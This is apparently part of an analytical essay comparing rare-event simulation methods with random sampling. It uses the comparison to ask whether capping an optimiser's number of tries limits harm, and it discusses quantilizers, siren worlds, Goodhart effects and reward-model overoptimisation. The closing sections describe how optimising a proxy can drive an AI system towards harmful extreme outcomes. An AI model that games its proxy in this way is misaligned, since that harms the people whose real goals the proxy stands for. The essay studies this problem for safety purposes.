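| Normal variable above 6, cross-entropy | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | The variable itself | 5,000 for 8% error | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Five-edge network, cross-entropy | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | Shortest path | 14,000 for 10% error | 540 |
| Shaken structure, subset simulation | 10⁻⁹ | 1,501 | Largest response | 161,000 for 10% error | 620,000 |
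| ACAS X, adaptive stress testing | None known | Up to 50 seeds | Miss distance and likelihood | 2,000 per encounter, to find a failure | Unknown |
| Cut-in crashes, Zhao and colleagues | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | Closeness to a crash | 94,000 for 16% error | 65 |
| Highway with camera, O'Kelly and colleagues | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | About 500 | Time to collision | 70,000 for 30% error | 2.5 |
| Highway crashes, Feng and colleagues | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | One action per car every 0.1 s | Short-term crash risk | 91,000 for 18% error, plus training | 2,100 before training |
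| Random inputs, Wu and Hilton | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | One token per position | Target token's logit | 65,536 model calls | Not reported |
| Single tokens, Yang and colleagues | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 tokens | Target token's log-probability | 38,700 to get within a factor of ten | 1,750 in computing time |
| Toxic story endings, Liu and colleagues | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Every token of the ending | Activations, then a toxicity score | 14,336 for 160% error | 2.2 |

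### Why the gains differ

Among the cases that produced a probability estimate, the simulation budgets differ by a factor of about 30, and the gains over plain Monte Carlo differ by a factor of more than ten million. Much of the spread in gains therefore comes from plain Monte Carlo, which needs a number of samples that grows as 1/p, where p is the failure probability.

The three-word events that Yang and colleagues tested show this clearly, because only the rarity changes while the model, response length and type of score stay the same. For words that have to appear in a fixed order, the gain in computing time, with training included, was 0.017 for an event of probability 2.6 × 10⁻³ and 35 for one of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying each of the five reported gains by its event's probability gives about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ every time. The search must therefore have taken about the same computing time for all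 five events, although the last was 2,000 times rarer than the first. Nearly all of that time went to the fixed training run. The search and plain sampling take the same computing time for events with a probability of about one in 23,000.

Liu and colleagues gained a factor of 2, while the network calculation gained a factor of 540 at the same probability, so rarity doesn't explain the difference. The score explains a good part of it. With random groups of unfinished stories, Liu and colleagues' method did worse than plain sampling. The network calculation's score is the length of the shortest path, which is the quantity that defines failure, and each edge length affects it smoothly or not at all.

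How a method uses its score also matters. Yang and colleagues found no measurable gain from a cross-entropy search that reinforced its best responses, in tests on 50-token responses and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Their own method, which follows the gradient of its signal, needed about 1,100 responses after training, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. The comparison isn't perfectly even because the cross-entropy search adjusted far fewer parameters, but that search did worse in preliminary tests when they gave it more parameters.

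The number of inputs explains less about the gain than one might expect. The structural case has three times as many inputs as the highway case and a far larger gain. Having many inputs mainly hurts methods that multiply a weight across all of them, which includes O'Kelly and colleagues' method but not subset simulation.

Directed search can look much more efficient than it is when the samples used for learning are left out. For ten-token responses, the trained proposal needs 250,000 times fewer responses than plain sampling, but only about 2,200 times fewer once the training responses are counted. On the highway without a camera, counting the learning runs turned an apparent gain into a loss.

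### Selection measured in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a way to compare the results of any search in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all possible outcomes by preference and find the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved. The optimisation power, in bits, is

log₂(1/fraction).

Each bit halves the set of outcomes that would have been good enough, so an outcome in the top thousandth takes about 10 bits and one in the top billionth takes about 30.

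Selecting for k bits with independent draws takes about 2ᵏ candidates. Wentworth's *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021) applies this rule to hiring. Testing all of the roughly ten billion people on Earth gives only about 33 bits, so testing alone cannot find a person with too many rare, unrelated skills. Training avoids this limit because the time needed to teach two skills is roughly the sum of the times for each, while the number of people to test for both is the product of the numbers for each.

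One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that his definition leaves out the number of trials, and so depends mostly on the size of the space. A reply, apparently by Yudkowsky, accepts that description. It says that the quantity measures a region of the space, and that one kind of search may get stuck where another succeeds at once. Subset simulation illustrates the difference between an event's rarity and the number of trials needed to find it. With 1,000 runs per level, each further factor of ten in rarity adds 900 runs.

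| Fraction reached | Bits | Independent draws | Subset simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10 | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 1,000,000 | 5,500 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 30 | 1,000,000,000 | 8,200 |
| 10⁻¹² | 40 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 10,900 |

The figures in the last column hold if raising the score leads steadily to the threshold and the aim is to reach it, not to estimate p accurately. The directed search also produces about 100 candidates past the threshold, while the independent draws produce one on average.

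In the max-cut problem, the cross-entropy optimiser used 19,000 evaluations to find a division that a random guess would hit with probability 10⁻¹²⁰, or about 400 bits. The best of 19,000 random divisions would reach 14 bits. A planted solution makes max-cut unusually easy for directed search, but it does not help independent draws.

### The argument that a limited search is safe

The argument for limiting an optimiser's number of tries holds for any proxy. If a fraction h of ordinary candidates would do serious harm, the top-scoring of n independent draws is harmful with probability at most nh, even if harmful candidates always score highest.

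*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) makes this argument about choosing between possible futures. A siren world looks irresistible to anyone who inspects it but hides something terrible. Siren worlds are rare because they must meet very specific criteria, so the best of a thousand random worlds is very unlikely to be one. But according to the post, a thousand random worlds probably don't include a good one either, and finding one might take a trillion.

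A related proposal limits how deep the selection goes. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, defined a quantilizer as an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected harm grows by a factor of at most 1/q. Picking from the top tenth, for example, causes at most ten times the expected harm of imitating the base distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), no other strategy within this limit does better. The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly when they act repeatedly.

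*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers building a quantilizer by sampling 1/q actions from a language model and returning the best. It concludes that this takes a lot of computing for few bits of selection, since a thousand samples give only ten. The post treats the amount of computing as a reason nobody would use a quantilizer. It could equally reassure someone worried about deep selection, who might expect it to keep q from getting very small.

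All this arithmetic assumes independent draws, which some people who use it have themselves doubted. *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*, an online discussion, opens with a question from someone who habitually pictures optimisation as sampling many points and keeping the best, but suspects that this describes most optimisers poorly. Manheim (2019), in *What does optimization mean again*, replies that gradient descent is nearly always far more efficient than examining random points. Demski's *Selection vs Control* attributes the difference to repetition. Natural selection filters again and again, so it can do far more than a filter that accepts or rejects only once.

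Subset simulation is repeated filtering of this kind, and it produces the populations a quantilizer draws from. The runs that pass the sixth level are draws from the base distribution restricted to its top millionth. A quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶ could therefore run on 5,500 evaluations instead of a million, and one with q = 10⁻⁹ on 8,200. This answers the complaint that quantilizers need too many evaluations, but it also makes very small values of q practical, and the safety guarantee is weak at those values. At q = 10⁻⁹ it allows harm to be up to a billion times more common than in the base distribution, whether the search took a billion draws or 8,200.

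A designer who wants Taylor's bound has to limit q directly and cannot rely on a small search budget to limit it. Subset simulation helps by giving a running estimate of how far into the tail the search has reached, but that estimate can be wrong, by a factor of 110 on Breitung's function.

### What carries over to an optimiser

Maximising a proxy is easier than most of the searches in the table because the search is guided by the very quantity it is meant to raise. The ACAS X testers had to hope that a smaller miss distance would lead to a near collision. An optimiser's score can't be flat across the whole region of interest unless the proxy only records pass or fail. Any high score will do, so the optimiser also can't fail as subset simulation does on Breitung's function, by ending up at the rarer kind of failure. It can still stall on a local maximum, as the search of the suspension model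 seems to have done.

It also has no probability to estimate, so it doesn't have to cover every region or keep its weights even. With small groups, subset simulation can reach a one-in-a-billion region in about 1/200 of the runs it needs to measure the probability to within 10%. Most of the gains in the table are for estimation, so they probably understate how much directed search reduces the number of runs needed to find a failure.

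A thousand independent tries reach about the top thousandth. The same number is enough for eleven levels of subset simulation with groups of 100, which reaches the top hundred-billionth. With groups that small, the search can go in the wrong direction, as the section on structures explained, but an optimiser that got stuck halfway would still reach about the top hundred-thousandth.

Gradients may further widen the gap between directed search and random sampling. One estimate in *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart* is that training an image classifier applies somewhere between thousands and trillions of bits of selection. This is a guess based on the classifiers' millions of parameters, not a measurement, but even a thousand bits is far beyond the reach of sampling, which would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ independent draws.

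### Conditions on the search

Directed search doesn't help an optimiser that cannot alter a candidate and score it again. Wentworth's recruiter can test applicants but can't breed slightly better ones from the best hundred, so the rule of 2ᵏ applies in full. An engineer could in principle build and launch each rocket design, as Manheim says, but 8,200 launches is not a limited search. Designers instead score candidates in a simulation, which makes directed search practical but adds the simulation's errors to those of the proxy. If an action changes the world irreversibly, a second try is possible only in a model.

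The proxy also has to improve in steps that the search can follow. The bits needed to reach the target divide into those the search can climb and those it has to guess. If the proxy starts to improve only inside a one-in-a-thousand patch, an optimiser aiming for the top billionth guesses ten bits and climbs twenty, which takes about 6,400 evaluations. If it has to guess twenty and climb ten, it needs more than a million. Each extra guessed bit doubles the number of evaluations needed for guessing, however efficient the rest of the search is.

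An isolated exception can be found only by guesswork. In the same online discussion, one answer compares local search to water flowing downhill from a random point in the United States. The water is much more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower, because much more land drains into the river. Random sampling would find equal areas of the two equally often. The answer applies this to an optimiser that designs rockets and is scored on human approval. A working rocket probably has many almost-working neighbours that lead to it, while a design that spells out a persuasive message to the experimenter stops working if anything changes. On this view, local search could be safer than random sampling at the same score.

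Another answer in the discussion describes the opposite landscape, where the proxy's errors form narrow spikes with broad bases. Gradient descent would climb these spikes, whereas random points would seldom land on the tips. Neither answer offers evidence about which landscape real proxies resemble.

Noise is another complication, though most of the simulators in the table avoid it by returning the same score for the same inputs. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) show in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that when scores are noisy, the usual version of the method maximises a quantile of the scores rather than their average. Suppose half the candidates always score 1, and the other half score 3 on three tries out of ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9. The top tenth of the scores all come from the second half, so the search moves towards candidates that scored well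 by luck but are worse on average. Goschin and colleagues propose weighting candidates in proportion to their scores, which corrects this.

### A high proxy score and a harmful outcome

The rare-event cases are evidence about how little computation a search can need to reach an extreme score. They are much weaker evidence about whether an extreme score will be harmful in other settings, because the researchers designed each score to rise as the system gets closer to failure. People choose a proxy, by contrast, because it usually rises with what they want.

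Bayes' rule separates the two questions. Let h again be the fraction of harmful candidates in the base distribution. Among candidates in the top fraction q by proxy score, the harmful fraction is

h × P(top q, given harmful) / q.

If harm is independent of the proxy, a harmful candidate is in the top q with probability q, so the risk after selection is still h. If every harmful candidate is in the top q, the risk rises to h/q, the worst case that Taylor's bound allows. With h = 10⁻¹² and q = 10⁻⁹, or about thirty bits of selection, the risk is one in a trillion in the first case and one in a thousand in the second. Directed search reduces the computation needed to reach small values of q, but it doesn't affect the probability that a harmful candidate is in the top q.

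A good case can be made that limited optimisers are safe. A siren world requires many unlikely details to occur together, and an inspector's approval may not rise as each detail falls into place. If it doesn't, a directed search has to guess the details, as independent draws do, so a limited budget does protect against siren worlds. The search is far more likely to end at an ordinary good candidate, because many broad slopes lead to those. Trained AI systems also may not search this way. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that trained programs are much less likely than people commonly believe to work by evaluating many candidates and returning the best. If so, the reach of directed search matters more for training, and for tools that search explicitly, than for what a trained model does by itself.

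The critic of proxies replies that harm can come from raising the proxy score itself, not just from exotic exceptions. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth studies a model with limited resources and several valuable features, only some of which the proxy counts. Under mild conditions, a search that converges on the highest proxy score drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources still spent on those features could raise the score instead.

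In Neth's example, the features are happiness x and beauty y. The true value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20 and neither feature is below zero. The search starts at x = 3 and y = 3, where the true value is 6. At first x can rise without lowering y, and the true value climbs to about 6.6. After that, every increase in x forces y down. At x = 4 the true value is back to 6, and at the maximum, x = 4.25, y is zero and the true value is 4.25. Steps of 0.1 reach that maximum in thirteen moves. No state along the way is isolated, and each step raises the proxy.

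Neth notes that the theorem describes where the search ends but can't give its speed without further assumptions. Low values of the omitted features may also not be disastrous. For example, starting from x = 2 and y = 2, the same search raises the true value from 4 to 4.25. The pattern isn't confined to two-variable examples, since Neth also cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who observed a similar rise and fall when they applied reinforcement learning to a simplified reward model.

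Blocking bad outcomes one at a time may not help much. *Edge instantiation* argues that if designers foresee and forbid one perverse solution, the highest-scoring remaining solution is likely to be at another extreme. A directed search would find the new one with little extra computation if the path to it is as smooth as the path to the previous one.

A small experiment in the Goodhart discussion tests the link between the two questions. Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a co-author trained one small neural network to serve as the true value and a second, the proxy, to imitate it from only 50 points. They then drew a million random points and optimized each with 50 steps of gradient descent on the proxy. The optimized points had lower true values than random points with the same proxy score. When they instead kept the best of 100 random points, they found no difference from random points with the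 same score. So in this setting, the search method affected a candidate's true value even at the same proxy score.

Then they trained the proxy to match the slope of the true value, rather than its height, at the sampled points. This reversed the result, and the improved points were now better than random ones. The networks were tiny and the averages cover ten repetitions, so the experiment doesn't show which case is typical. But it is evidence against any general claim that directed search is worse, or better, than sampling at equal scores.

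The critic has the stronger argument about how far search can reach. When an optimiser can easily revise its candidates and small revisions can gradually raise the proxy score, the claim that a thousand tries can't reach the top billionth is wrong by a wide margin. One can still argue that harmful candidates are isolated, or no more common at the top than elsewhere. That may well be true of many proxies, but counting tries can't establish it. Subset simulation suggests one way to check, because it produces a group of candidates at every level of the proxy. If someone can measure the true value of a few dozen candidates from each group, the averages would show whether true value is still rising with the proxy or has begun to fall.
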